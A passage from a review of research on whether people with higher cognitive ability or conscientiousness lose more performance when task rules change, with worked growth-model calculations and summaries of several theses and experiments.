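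The researchers then divided conscientiousness into its parts. The harm came from the traits that make someone dependable (order, dutifulness and deliberation), not from competence, achievement striving or self-discipline. A plausible explanation is that an orderly, dutiful person who has learned a rule may keep applying it after it stops working, while an ambitious person has no particular reason to hold on to it.

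The researchers had not predicted this pattern, so it needed replicating, and the 2003 team experiment came close to replicating it. After the link failed, teams did better if their members were higher in achievement striving and openness and lower in dependability. In LePine's dissertation, which treated conscientiousness as a single trait, conscientiousness had no overall effect on adaptation. This would be expected if achievement striving helps and dependability hurts, because the two effects would partly cancel out.

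The results for dependability are also harder to explain by continued learning than the results for ability. Abler people might pull further ahead on almost any task as they practice. It is less obvious why orderly people would start to fall behind through ordinary practice when they had shown no disadvantage over the first 25 aircraft. Their difficulty suggests that the rule changes demanded something new, even if the growing effect of ability was partly due to faster learning.

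Conscientiousness may also affect how much ability helps. In the dissertation, ability had a stronger effect on adaptation in more conscientious teams, perhaps because ability helps only when members make an effort. Rayne (2010), in *Individual Adaptation*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Memphis, also found that ability and conscientiousness interacted. The 69 college students in that study worked alone on a different computer simulation, Distributed Dynamic Decision Making, and ability predicted their performance across different levels of workload.

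Rayne's study is a weaker check on the earlier experiments than it first appears, because a heavier workload, like the extra targets in Jundt's experiment, doesn't force anyone to replace an old method. Rayne expected openness to predict performance, but it did not. This could mean that openness helps only when people need a new approach. The sample may also have been too small to detect its effect. A study of 69 people will miss a true correlation of .2 more often than it finds it.

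## 2007 to 2009: a new model finds that abler people lose more

LePine's experiments couldn't separate adapting to a rule change from continuing to learn faster than others. In a 2007 thesis, the psychologist Jonas Lang addressed this problem by estimating each person's trend before the change. Two years later, Lang and Bliese presented the method and its results in a journal article. People with higher GMA fell further below their own earlier trend when the task changed. Lang and Bliese found no evidence that GMA was related to reacquisition adaptation, the change in a person's learning rate.

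Abler people were still ahead after the change, but by less than before. Whether that means they adapted badly depends on why their lead shrank.

### A new map with three opponents

Lang measured the GMA of 184 participants with three ability tests and had them play six trials of a computer tank-battle game. After the third trial, the battle moved without warning to a new map with three opponents. What players had learned about the old map no longer helped them, but their general skill at the game presumably still did. The new version may also have been harder, which would make this a less pure test of adapting than LePine's hidden rule change.

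Part of the data is public. *Tank data from Bliese and Lang (2016)*, an R Documentation help page for the statistical language R, describes a file with 12 scores for each of 184 people, with the task changing after the sixth. Each of the six trials in the thesis may therefore combine two of these scores. The file includes the participants' conscientiousness but not their GMA, so other researchers can't use it to repeat the analysis of ability.

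### Four numbers for each player

The discontinuous growth model describes each person's scores with a straight line that may jump and change slope when the task changes:

Y = π0 + π1·SA + π2·TA + π3·RA + e

Y is the person's score on a given trial, and e is whatever the line misses, such as a lucky shot. SA, TA and RA stand for skill acquisition, transition adaptation and reacquisition adaptation. They are counters that the researcher sets in advance, with the same values for everyone:

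| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| TA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The four π values differ from person to person. On the first trial all the counters are zero, so π0 is the person's baseline performance. On the next two trials only SA goes up, so π1 is how much the person improves per trial before the change.

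SA keeps rising after the change, so the model extends the person's old trend into trials 4, 5 and 6, as if the game had not changed. TA changes from 0 to 1 at trial 4, and π2 is the difference between the person's score on that trial and the score the old trend predicted. RA starts rising one trial later, so π3 is the difference between the person's new rate of improvement and the old one.

The invented clerks Ana and Ben illustrate this, with eight hours in place of six trials. Ana began at 60 correct files and gained 10 an hour, so she would have reached 100 in the fifth hour. She got 60, so her π2 is −40. Afterwards she gained 8 an hour, 2 fewer than before, so her π3 is −2. Ben began at 64 and gained 2 an hour, so he would have reached 72 in the fifth hour, but he got 56. His π2 is −16 and his π3 is +2. These numbers reproduce both clerks' records exactly. For example, Ana's result in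 the last hour is 60 + 7×10 − 40 − 3×2 = 84.

To bring in ability, the researcher adds four more equations, one for each π. In their general form they are

π0 = β00 + β01·GMA + u0

π1 = β10 + β11·GMA + u1

π2 = β20 + β21·GMA + u2

π3 = β30 + β31·GMA + u3

GMA is measured in standard deviations from the average, so the first β in each line describes a person of average ability. The second β is how much the π value differs for someone one standard deviation higher in ability. The u terms are differences between people that ability does not explain. β21 is negative if abler people lose more when the task changes, and β31 is positive if they recover their learning rate better.

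The software estimates all of this at once from everyone's scores. This is better than fitting a separate line to each player, because three trials give little information about one person's trend. But the analysis still has to account for the dependence among each person's scores. Bliese's guide to such analyses, *Multilevel Models in R*, recommends checking whether scores from neighboring occasions are more alike than scores from distant ones. In the guide's example, which follows the job satisfaction of 495 people over three surveys, the errors on neighboring surveys correlate .37. Ignoring this correlation can make a result look more certain than it is.

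### Two ways to count a loss

Ana's correct files fell from 90 to 60, a loss of 30 that researchers call an absolute change. The model calculates a relative change, which is a loss of 40 because it also counts the 10 files she would have gained if she had kept improving as she had in the morning.

*Understanding Relative and Absolute Change in Discontinuous Growth Models* (Bliese and Lang, 2016) shows how a researcher can test either by setting the counters differently. For the absolute version, the researcher holds SA at its last pre-change value, so over six trials it runs 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2. The old trend then no longer continues past the change, so TA measures the actual jump from one trial to the next, and RA measures the actual rate of improvement afterwards.

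The choice between relative and absolute measures can reverse comparisons of both reacquisition and immediate loss. Ben does better than Ana on relative reacquisition, but Ana does better in absolute terms because she was gaining 8 files an hour and Ben 4. For immediate loss, suppose one clerk has been gaining 10 files an hour and drops from 80 to 75, while another has leveled off at 80 and drops to 70. The first clerk lost 5 files and the second lost 10. But the first would have reached 90 without the change, so that clerk's relative loss is 15, while the second's is still 10.

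Biesanz, Deeb-Sossa and colleagues (2004) show in *The Role of Coding Time in Estimating and Interpreting Growth Curve Models* that the way a researcher codes time exactly determines the estimates and their standard errors. If RA ran 1, 2, 3 after the change instead of 0, 1, 2, Ana's line would look the same, but her π2 would be −38, because it would measure the gap between the new and old lines in the last hour before the change, when nobody had seen the new rules.

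A manager who wants to know how many more mistakes there will be this hour than last needs the absolute loss. The relative loss is closer to the effect of the change, because it allows for the improvement people would have made anyway. However, it depends on a guess about how they would have performed if the task had not changed. People usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly, so a straight line through three early trials probably overestimates their later performance.

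The model can also describe changes outside the laboratory. *Transition Processes* (Bliese, Adler and Flynn, 2017) reviews its use for studying transitions in general and calls the part after the event "recovery". *Create Coding Matrix for Discontinuous Growth Model* (Bliese) provides a program that sets the counters when the event comes at a different time for each unit, as when employees leave different stores in different months. The researcher must still know when each event happened and have scores from before it, so that there is an earlier trend to compare with.

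### The shrinking lead

The thesis gives the following estimates, in game points:

| | Player of average GMA | Difference for each standard deviation of GMA |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline performance (π0) | −4.68 | 5.61 |
| Skill acquisition (π1) | 6.38 | 0.80 |
| Transition adaptation (π2) | −8.93 | −4.06 |
| Reacquisition adaptation (π3) | −4.49 | −0.54 |

For each additional standard deviation of GMA, players fell 4.06 points further below their earlier trend (p = .006). If ability were unrelated to the size of the shortfall, a result at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 6 times in 1,000. The size of the effect is less certain, because the p-value implies that values from roughly −7 to −1 are compatible with the data. The effects of ability on skill acquisition and reacquisition were not significant.

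With these estimates we can work out the scores of a typical abler player, one standard deviation above average in GMA, and a typical less able player, one standard deviation below. On trial 4, SA is 3, TA is 1 and RA is 0, so the abler player's score is

(−4.68 + 5.61) + 3 × (6.38 + 0.80) + (−8.93 − 4.06) = 9.5

The less able player's score comes from the same sum with the ability terms subtracted. Over the whole game, the model gives these scores:

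| Trial | Abler player | Less able player | Abler player's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −10.3 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 | −4.7 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 15.3 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 4 (after the change) | 9.5 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 13.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 |

The change cuts the more able player's lead almost in half, but that player is still ahead on every trial and would be the better choice for the new map.

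At the change, the less able player's score rises slightly, from 0.9 to 1.6, while the abler player's score falls by 5.8 points to 9.5. The model measures loss against the score each player was on course to reach. The less able player was on course for about 6.5, so the loss is 4.9 points. The abler player was on course for 22.5, so the loss is 13.0 points.

So abler players lose more by either measure. The difference in absolute change is −3.26 points for each standard deviation of GMA, the sum of 0.80 and −4.06. The estimates alone aren't enough to tell whether −3.26 is statistically significant, because that also depends on how the errors in the two figures are related.

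The gap between −4.06 and −3.26 also shows how much of the effect could come from a projection that is too high. If the map had never changed and the abler players' lead had simply stopped growing after trial 3, the model would still have shown an ability effect of −0.80, because its straight-line projection assumes the lead keeps growing. Ordinary leveling off is unlikely to explain the full −4.06, because the lead would have had to shrink by almost half in a single trial of the same game.

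Relearning is harder to judge. After the change, the abler player improves by about 2.2 points per trial and the less able player by 1.6, down from 7.2 and 5.6. The abler player's rate fell slightly more but is still slightly higher. By the last trial, the abler player has not quite returned to the pre-change score of 15.3, while the less able player passes their old score immediately.

The lack of a clear relationship between ability and reacquisition is weaker evidence than it may look, because only three trials followed the change, which makes a trend hard to estimate precisely. Reacquisition is also measured relative to each person's own earlier learning rate, so abler people may still be better at learning the changed task.

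### The spread of scores

Before the change, players' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.9 points on trial 3. On trial 4 it was 14.1. As in the clerks' office, the abler group's lead depends on this spread as well as on the correlation. On trial 3 the correlation was .31, so each standard deviation of GMA was worth

.31 × 21.9 = 6.8 points

On trial 4 the correlation was .26, and each standard deviation was worth

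.26 × 14.1 = 3.7 points

These are close to the growth model's figures of 7.2 and 4.0. The correlation fell only from .31 to .26, which could easily be chance in a sample of 184. If it had stayed at .31, the smaller spread of scores alone would have reduced the abler players' advantage to 4.4 points. Most of the abler players' extra loss therefore comes from everyone's scores moving closer together. The correlation would have had to rise to .48 for abler players to lose no more points than others.

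Players' relative positions changed very little. If scores follow a bell curve, the abler of two randomly chosen players had about a 60 percent chance of scoring higher on trial 3 and a 58 percent chance on trial 4. An employer who used a GMA test to pick the better performer would have done about equally well before and after the change.

This result does not fit Murphy's argument that ability matters more when people are dealing with something unfamiliar. If that were so, the correlation should have risen on trial 4, as LePine and colleagues' results from 2000 would also suggest. But the first three trials may have been so unfamiliar that players never reached what Murphy calls a maintenance stage. In that case, the change did not move them out of that stage, and the experiment did not test this part of Murphy's argument.

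The smaller spread might only mean that the new version of the game gave good players less chance to show their skill. If a teacher marks one test out of 100 and the next out of 50, the best student's lead will probably halve, but that wouldn't mean the student had adapted badly to the second test. Facing three opponents on an unfamiliar map might shrink skilled players' lead in a similar way, if even they get destroyed early and have little time to score.

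But the spread might also have shrunk because good players lost their advantage. If they had worked out tactics for the old map and weaker players had not, a new map that made those tactics useless would bring the two groups' scores closer together. The smaller spread would then be the result of a real loss, and correcting for it would hide what Lang wanted to measure.

On trial 1, before anyone had practiced, the abler player led by 11.2 points. If the change had only wiped out what players learned during the first three trials, the lead should have returned to about 11 points, but it fell to 7.9. Either the new version separates good players from bad ones less than the old version did, or abler players' habits from the old map hurt their play on the new one.

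A comparison group that played the new version from the start, and so had no habits to unlearn, would help settle this. If their scores also had a spread of about 14 points, and each standard deviation of GMA predicted a score about 4 points higher, the new game itself would explain why the abler players' lead shrank. If GMA made a much larger difference in this group, something the abler experienced players carried over from the old version must have hurt them.

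Better statistics can't replace such a group. Bliese warns that the spread of repeated scores often changes over time, and that the analysis has to allow for this to get correct standard errors. Allowing for it shows more accurately how certain the −4.06 is, but the figure is still in points, and a point may not be worth the same on both maps. Dividing each trial's scores by their spread would put the trials on a common scale, but it would also remove any real loss that brought good and bad players closer together.

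### Why high scorers lose more

A loss score favors people who started low, because it is calculated from the starting score. If s₁ and s₂ are the spreads before and after the change, and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, then the correlation between people's starting scores and how much their scores change is

(r·s₂ − s₁) / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂)

The correlation between players' scores on trial 3 and their change from trial 3 to trial 4 is negative whenever the spread of scores gets smaller. With spreads of 21.9 and 14.1, and assuming that scores on the two trials correlate .6, it is −.77. This result follows from the two spreads and the assumed correlation, none of which measures flexibility, but a researcher could mistake it for strong evidence that skilled players are inflexible.

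Luck is part of the reason. Some players with very high scores on trial 3 were having a good round and would probably have scored lower on the next trial anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. But this doesn't explain why people with high GMA lost more. The ability tests were separate from the game, so luck on trial 3 was as likely to help a less able player as an abler one, and it cancels out when we compare the two groups.

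Ability is linked to the loss because abler players had a real lead before the change. The growth model has the same problem, because it compares people with a projection based on their earlier scores, and that projection is higher for people who were doing well.

We could instead compare people who were doing equally well before the change. Suppose again that scores on trials 3 and 4 in Lang's data correlate .6. Among players with the same trial 3 score, we estimate that each additional standard deviation of GMA would predict a trial 4 score about 1.2 points *higher*. The estimate stays positive unless the two trials correlate above .84, which would be very high for two single rounds of a game.

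The same scores can therefore show that abler people lose more than others, and that they do better than others who started at the same level. Statisticians call this Lord's paradox, after Frederic Lord, who described it in 1967. Both findings can be true because the two analyses compare different things. The growth model compares how much the abler and less able groups lost, while the adjusted analysis compares abler and less able people with equal starting scores, who are not typical of their groups.

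The adjusted comparison has the opposite bias. An abler player who scored the same as a less able one on trial 3 was more likely to be having a bad round, and should improve on the next trial for that reason alone. If a quarter of the variation on trial 3 was luck, the abler player's advantage would fall from 1.2 points to about 0.2. If the two trials also correlated somewhat more than .6, the advantage would become a small disadvantage.

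These calculations are rough because they rest on assumed figures, but they suggest that, among people who really were equally good at the game, ability made little difference to how well they adapted to the change. There is fairly good evidence that abler people lose more, but much weaker evidence that they do so because they are abler rather than because they were further ahead before the change.

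### Is ability a liability?

By 2012 several groups of experimental psychologists had reported that less able people can perform better in certain conditions, including time pressure, being judged by others and unpredictable changes to a task. Beier and Oswald (2012) object to this conclusion in *Is cognitive ability a liability?*, citing more than a century of research that links cognitive ability to success at work, in education and in everyday life. They reinterpret the newer experiments and conclude that these also fit the view that ability helps.

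Lang's results support their objection. If ability were a liability in the tank game, less able players would do better than abler ones at some point, and they never do. A person with large savings can lose more in a stock market crash than a person with small savings and still be richer afterwards, so it would be odd to call savings a disadvantage.

Still, the larger loss can matter in practice when other people have planned around the earlier performance. Suppose the insurance company stops checking Ana's decisions because she gets 90 files out of 100 right, but keeps checking Ben's. When the rules change, Ana makes 40 mistakes an hour and Ben makes 44. A supervisor catches Ben's mistakes but nobody catches Ana's, so hers do more damage even though she is still the better clerk.

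Beier and Oswald base their reinterpretation on resource theories, which explain performance by how much attention a person has available and how much the task demands. In these theories, abler people have more attention to give, and this helps them most on tasks of moderate difficulty, because almost everyone does well on very easy tasks and badly on tasks that demand more attention than anyone has.

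A change that makes a task much harder could therefore shrink the abler people's lead without making them less flexible. The results from the tank game are consistent with this. The average player's score fell from 8.1 to 5.5 when the map changed, and then rose by only 1.9 points per trial, compared with 6.4 before. But players would also have improved more slowly if their old habits kept interfering, or if they were nearing the limit of what they could learn.

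Beier and Oswald recommend that researchers test tasks of more varied difficulty to separate such explanations. If difficulty is responsible, abler players should keep more of their lead when the new map is easier, and they might even extend it if the change makes the game easier than before. If old habits are responsible, making the new map easier should help these players less than making it more like the old one.

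They also want researchers to study people with a wider range of abilities. LePine's and Jundt's participants were college students, so the less able among them may have been close to average for the population. The results may not apply to a workforce that includes people with much lower ability.

They also recommend studying how people solve the problem as well as how many points they score. In the tank game, that would mean recording how long players kept using tactics from the old map. If habits or overconfidence caused the larger loss, abler players should have stuck with the old tactics longer than less able players who had been doing equally well. If the abler players switched just as quickly and still lost more points, the new game probably gave them less room to outperform everyone else.

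## Since 2009: how goals, complexity and the kind of change alter the result

In the tank game, abler players lost more when the map changed, either because of their ability or because they had a bigger lead to lose. Later researchers varied people's goals, the complexity of the task, the kind of change, and what people did with their old knowledge. Most of this work provides little evidence on whether abler people lose more. The experiment that tested this most directly got the opposite result from the tank game.

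### Pricing stocks with a formula that changes

For a doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, *Fool Me Once, Shame on You; Fool Me Twice, Shame on Me*, Howe (2014) asked 261 students to estimate the share prices of 270 invented companies. Each company had three index numbers, for advertising, market share and revenue growth, and participants had 20 seconds to enter a price. The screen showed the last four companies with their correct prices, so participants could work out how much each number mattered. About a tenth of the variation in prices was random, so even someone who knew the formula would often be slightly off.

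The formula changed twice without warning. These are the weights it gave to each number:

| Companies | Advertising | Market share | Revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 90 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 91 to 180 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 181 to 270 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Suppose a company scores 100 for advertising, 160 for market share and 60 for growth. The weights give it a value of 130 in the first phase, 81 in the second and about 106 in the third. Someone who has learned to look mainly at market share will price this company far too high after the first change. After the second change, looking for the one number that matters most no longer helps.

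These were hidden rule changes, like the ones in LePine's aircraft task, but they also made the formula more complex. Howe rescaled the correct prices so that they had the same average and spread in all three phases, a safeguard the tank game lacked. Without the rescaling, someone who typed 100 every time would have seemed to improve.

Participants had one of three goals. Some only had to do their best. Others had a difficult performance goal, which was to get within $7 of the correct price every time. The rest had a learning goal, which was to find good strategies.

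Howe expected people with higher ability to lose more performance at the first change and less at the second, because by then they would have learned how to adapt. The main analysis covered the 168 people with a do-your-best or performance goal. At the first change, people with higher ability lost significantly less (t = 2.6, a result this strong would occur about 1 time in 100 if ability made no difference). Ability did not significantly predict the loss at the second change or relearning after either change.

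### A lead that shrinks with practice

Based on a rough reconstruction from the coefficients in the thesis, the average participant's accuracy score in the do-your-best group fell from about 177 to 172.5 when the formula first changed. The drop was about 2.7 points for someone one standard deviation above average in ability and about 6.1 points for someone one standard deviation below.

The growth model in the thesis makes this difference look much larger, with losses of about 3.8 and 11.4 points. Its projection assumes that people keep improving at their initial rate, but participants had stopped improving by the end of the first phase. The less able participants had improved fastest early on, so their projection was the most inflated, and some of their extra loss was progress they would probably never have made. The absolute figures are a better guide, although the thesis doesn't test whether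 the difference between them is significant.

The following table shows how far the more able participants led the less able ones at four points in the experiment. The published coefficients are rounded, so these leads could be off by a point or more.

| Goal | First block | Just before the first change | Just after the first change | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
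| Performance goal | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the do-your-best group, ability made a large difference when the task was new, a small one once people had practiced, and a larger one again when the formula changed. Murphy's theory of transition and maintenance stages predicts much the same pattern.

In both experiments, the change undid at least part of what practice had done to the abler people's lead. In the tank game, the lead grew during practice and shrank when the map changed, while in the pricing task it shrank during practice and grew when the formula changed. If this holds generally, abler people will lose more on tasks where practice has put them further ahead, and less where it has let others catch up. Whether practice widens or narrows the lead depends partly on how much there is to learn. Once everyone has roughly worked out a simple pricing formula, abler people have little room to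 pull away, whereas players in a tank battle can keep finding better tactics.

Two experiments are not enough to establish such a rule, and the stock-pricing result needs replicating. Howe tested 21 numbered hypotheses, most of them about personality and goals, and found support for none. With so many tests, one significant result in an unexpected direction could be a fluke. In a further analysis comparing the do-your-best and learning-goal groups, more able people also lost less (t = 3.0). But both analyses use the same do-your-best group, so they aren't independent confirmations.

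### Performance goals and choking

Five years later, the same researcher published a study of repeated changes in the same kind of task, probably using the same data. *General Mental Ability and Goal Type as Antecedents of Recurrent Adaptive Task Performance* (Howe, 2019) reports that ability mainly helped people with a do-your-best or learning goal, particularly after the second change. Ability made almost no difference among people with a performance goal, because performance goals helped less able people and hindered more able ones.

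Howe explains this with the idea of choking, or performing worse than expected, which comes from experiments by the psychologist Sian Beilock and colleagues on tasks such as mental arithmetic and golf putting. People with a large working memory tend to use demanding methods that work very well when nothing else takes up their attention. Under pressure, they have less attention to spare and fall back on simpler methods, so they lose their advantage. People who were already using simple methods get worse by less.

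On this account, more able people lose their advantage because of pressure, whether or not they have old habits to unlearn. A clerk who must get every file right may choke under that pressure even when no rule has changed. A rule change makes choking more likely because the work gets harder just as the clerk is falling short of the target.

The figures in the thesis fit only part of this explanation. At the first change, less able participants lost about 6.1 points when they had to do their best and 3.9 when they had a performance goal. Abler participants lost about 2.7 and 3.2. The performance goal therefore reduced the less able participants' loss by about two points and increased the abler participants' loss by about half a point, so most of the narrowing came from less able people doing better. Choking doesn't explain that improvement. A demanding target may have made them try harder.

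The evidence that goals changed the effect of ability on the immediate loss is also weaker than it may appear. Ability had a significant effect in the do-your-best group and almost none in the performance-goal group, but the difference between the two effects was just short of significant (t = 1.9). Howe concluded in the thesis that goals made no significant difference here, while the article gives them a larger role. If both works use the same experiment, the conclusion depends partly on how the data are analyzed.

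LePine's dissertation gives the article some independent support, since ability appeared to matter more in that study when goals were easy. But this pattern did not appear in LePine's later team article.

Goals made a clearer difference to relearning. With a learning goal, abler people's learning rate rose more after the first change than other people's did (t = 3.4). With a performance goal it did not, and the difference between the two goal groups was significant (t = 2.3). But reacquisition adaptation compares people's relearning with their own earlier learning, and abler people in the learning-goal group had improved more slowly than others in the first phase, perhaps because they started out well ahead. For each extra point on the ability test, their initial rate of improvement was 0.47 lower before the change and about 0.18 higher after it. Much of the larger rise therefore reflects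 their slow start, although they also relearned somewhat faster than other people.

### Does commitment to a goal make the loss worse?

LePine found that difficult goals neither helped nor hurt teams overall. Wohler's doctoral thesis, *Motivated to Adapt* (University of Missouri-St. Louis, 2014), found the same for individuals. Neither goals set by the experimenter nor goals participants chose themselves affected the immediate loss or the later relearning.

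When the task changed, though, more committed people lost more performance if their goal had been assigned, but less if they had set it themselves. Someone determined to meet another person's target may keep using the method that used to reach it, while someone who chose the target may feel freer to reconsider. The experiment did not manipulate commitment, however, so other differences between more and less committed people could explain the result.

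Wohler also had some participants form an implementation intention, a plan of the form "when this happens, I will do that", which helps people act quickly without having to think. When the task changed, participants with a plan had a larger immediate loss in performance, but the plan made no difference to how they relearned. This is good evidence that automatic responses can add to the immediate loss, because the plan came from the experimenter and not from the participants' own experience or skill.

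Earlier research reviewed by Wohler shows that it can be hard to give up a method that has worked. In a 2000 study by Pino Audia, Edwin Locke and Ken Smith, people who had been successful were more satisfied with their old strategies and kept using them after a radical change. Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer found in 2006 that people persisted with outdated strategies even when they had a hint that a change was coming or could earn money by performing well. If more able people have had more success, they might persist longer, but neither study compared people of different ability.

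### Were abler people slower to notice?

If success makes abler people overconfident, they should be slower to notice that the rules have changed. Howe tried to measure this from response times. People usually slow down when feedback surprises them, so Howe counted a participant as having noticed the change at their first unusually slow response. A response was unusually slow if it took longer than about 95 percent of the responses expected from that person's previous 15 trials.

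By this measure, 59 percent of participants noticed the first change within 15 trials and 61 percent noticed the second. Ability did not predict who noticed sooner. On any given trial, people with a learning goal were about 64 percent as likely to notice the first change as people told to do their best.

This would count against the overconfidence argument if the measure worked, but it probably picks up little except chance. If each response has a 5 percent chance of being unusually slow for no particular reason, the chance of at least one such response in 15 trials is

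1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 0.54

So about 54 percent of participants would seem to notice a change even if nothing had changed, which is close to the 59 percent in the thesis. Researchers could test this better by asking participants what they thought was going on, or by tracking when they stopped giving market share so much weight.

### Complexity

Beier and Oswald wanted researchers to vary task difficulty, since more able people might lose their lead simply because a task becomes too hard for everyone. In *Dynamic performance*, a doctoral thesis at Maastricht University, Walkowiak (2020) varied complexity in a simulated air traffic control task. Participants had to spot pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other and change their speed or altitude. The complex version had 18 aircraft and four such pairs, and the simpler version had 15 aircraft and three pairs.

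One analysis covered only how people learned the task before anything changed. More able participants kept an advantage throughout the simpler version, but in the complex version their small advantage had disappeared by the end. Walkowiak suggests that the more able participants choked because the extra aircraft took up attention that their more demanding strategies needed. Boredom could also explain the result, but bored participants should have slackened more in the simpler version.

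This result shows that more able people can lose their lead even when the rules stay the same. If a change also makes the task more complex, as it did in Howe's experiment and probably in the tank game, a shrinking lead might have nothing to do with adapting. But the evidence is thin, because the effect was only just significant (t = −2.1) and the model behind it seems to include only 71 of the 126 participants whose data survived a technical fault.

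After the practice trials, the same task changed without warning. Walkowiak gives correlations between ability and performance before and after the change:

| Version of the task | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler | .04 | .13 |
| Complex | .19 | .17 |

None of these correlations is significant, and each comes from only about 60 to 75 people. Ability may have mattered slightly more after the change in the simpler version, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Correlations also can't show who lost more points.

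They do allow a comparison between people who performed equally well before the change. Performance before and after the change correlated .76 in the simpler version and .85 in the complex one. Among people with the same earlier performance, one extra standard deviation of ability then predicts a later score about 0.10 standard deviations higher in the simpler version and 0.01 higher in the complex one. That is close to no effect, as was probably the case in the tank game.

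When the task changed, people who had been doing the simpler version immediately got worse, while those doing the complex version got better. Walkowiak argues that the simpler version soon became routine, so participants stopped thinking about what they were doing, and that those in the complex version were still solving each problem deliberately, which made it easier to notice the change and find a new approach. Complexity did not affect relearning.

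Walkowiak relates this to a mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, which killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Night shifts are normally quiet for air traffic controllers, but that night a controller working alone on a backup radar system also had to handle a delayed flight. The accident had dozens of causes, so it can't confirm the theory. It does show why the theory matters for safety, since automation that gives controllers little to do might also make them less ready to respond when it fails.

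### Consistency

Walkowiak also compared consistent and inconsistent versions of a task, this time having participants direct aircraft to the right airports. People doing the consistent version could keep applying the same rule, while those doing the inconsistent version could not predict what would come next. When the task changed, performance fell more in the inconsistent group. As with complexity, the two groups did not differ in relearning.

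This is hard to reconcile with the explanation for complexity. A consistent task is easy to turn into a routine, so if routines cause the loss, people with the consistent task should have lost more. Walkowiak argues that the inconsistent task took up all of people's attention and left none for noticing the change. But the complex task also took up a lot of attention, and in that case the demand supposedly helped. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, but together they could account for almost any result. A stronger test would measure attention directly, or vary complexity and consistency in the same experiment to see how they combine.

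The comparisons after the change were between versions of the task, not between people of different ability, but they give a reason to expect the effect of ability to vary by task. If more able people turn a simple task into a routine sooner, a change could disrupt their performance more than other people's. They would not have this disadvantage on a task that nobody can make routine.

### Different kinds of change

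The results of the experiments so far are hard to compare because the experiments differ in many other ways besides what changed. Jundt's radar experiment compared three kinds of change within one task. One made the task harder, another required people to use new information, and the third required them to prioritize their actions differently. People tended to do better after the change if they had noticed it, learned the relevant facts about it and switched to a suitable strategy, but not all of these relationships held for all three kinds of change.

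This supports treating adaptation as a series of steps, and ability could help with one step but not another. But the results don't prove that each step causes the next, because people who are good at the task in general may be better at every step.

Jundt also prompted some participants to plan, monitor their progress and judge whether their strategies worked, but emphasizes findings about these steps themselves, not the prompts. The experiment tested whether ability mattered more for some kinds of change than others. But it measured effectiveness after the change with a single score, so it could not separate the immediate loss from relearning.

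### Trying to remember the old rules

The idea that abler people lose more because of old habits assumes that old knowledge gets in the way. Niessen and Lang (2020) tested that assumption in *Cognitive Control Strategies and Adaptive Performance in a Complex Work Task*. Participants landed simulated planes under one set of four rules and then under another. Between the two, the experimenters told them either to forget the old rules or to remember them. The change was no surprise, since everyone had to study the new rules and pass a test on them before continuing.

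Under one set of rules, planes whose call signs began with B or K had to use a long runway, and every plane had to use a runway in line with the wind. Under the other set, B and K planes had to use a north-south runway, and the wind determined whether the runway should be long or short. In a north-south wind, a B plane goes to the long north-south runway under both sets. In an east-west wind, it goes to the long east-west runway under the first set and the short north-south one under the second. The two sets give the same runway for half of the possible combinations of plane and wind, so people who mixed up the rules would still be right some of the time.

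In the first experiment, Niessen and Lang randomly assigned 66 working adults to groups. The adults landed 240 planes under each set of rules. The second experiment had 105 undergraduates, who landed 192 planes under each set, and it included a group told only to learn the new rules.

People who tried to remember the old rules did worse when the rules changed. In both experiments, their rule violations rose by about four more per trial than those of people who tried to forget. In the second experiment, they rose by nearly eight more than those of people who just had to learn the new rules. These differences are large, since participants averaged about seven violations per trial after the change. (One table in the article implies the opposite for the first experiment, but the text and the other figures show that the remembering group did worse.) The groups did not differ in relearning, so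 those who tried to remember did not catch up.

Trying to remember the old rules did have a benefit. In a surprise test at the end of the first experiment, the remembering group recognized an average of 3.3 of the four old rules, and the forgetting group 2.2. In the second experiment, the averages were 2.6 and 2.0, not a significant difference. The group that had only learned the new rules recognized 1.7. An insurance company that might go back to its old rules could reasonably accept some extra mistakes now so that its clerks would remember those rules later.

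Telling people to forget the old rules worked no better than telling them to learn the new ones. People seem to drop outdated rules fairly well by themselves unless something makes them hold on. These experiments give stronger evidence about old knowledge than the studies of experts do, because they changed how people treated that knowledge while giving everyone similar practice.

Niessen and Lang did not report a measure of ability, so their experiments can't show whether people with higher ability hold on to old rules more. Such people may remember the old rules better without trying and confuse them with the new ones more often, or they may be better at keeping the two sets apart. A future experiment could test this by giving an ability test first and checking whether the instruction to remember harms high scorers more.

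### Speed and cognitive flexibility

General ability tests combine several narrower abilities, which could have opposite effects on adaptation. A graduate thesis that used Lang and Bliese's growth model tested some of them separately. People with faster reactions and perception did better at the start and learned faster, but neither kind of speed predicted how well they coped with an unexpected change. Reder and Schunn similarly found that processing speed did not predict who adapted to a new mix of planes.

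The thesis also measured cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between different rules or ways of thinking. People with higher flexibility made more errors after the change than those with lower flexibility, even though flexibility ought to help when a task changes. None of the abilities predicted relearning, and task complexity did not alter the effect of ability.

Of all the later results, this is the closest to Lang and Bliese's finding, although it concerns a narrower ability. One possible explanation is that flexible people try more alternatives when their usual method fails, and make more mistakes while doing so. Another is that they made fewer errors before the change, so their performance had more room to get worse. Flexibility tests may also measure something too specific to carry over to task-change experiments. In those tests, people are usually told when to switch, or can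 tell fairly easily, whereas in a task-change experiment they have to work it out themselves. The weak correlations among Snow and colleagues' three adaptation scores are consistent with this last explanation.

The table lists what each experiment found about ability. "No clear effect" means the result was not significant, which in groups of this size does not rule out a modest effect.

| Study | Change | Effect of GMA on immediate loss | Effect of GMA on relearning |
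|---|---|---|---|
| Howe, thesis; 168 people with do-your-best or performance goals | First new pricing formula | Abler people lost less | No clear effect |
| Same 168 people | Second new pricing formula | No clear effect | No clear effect |
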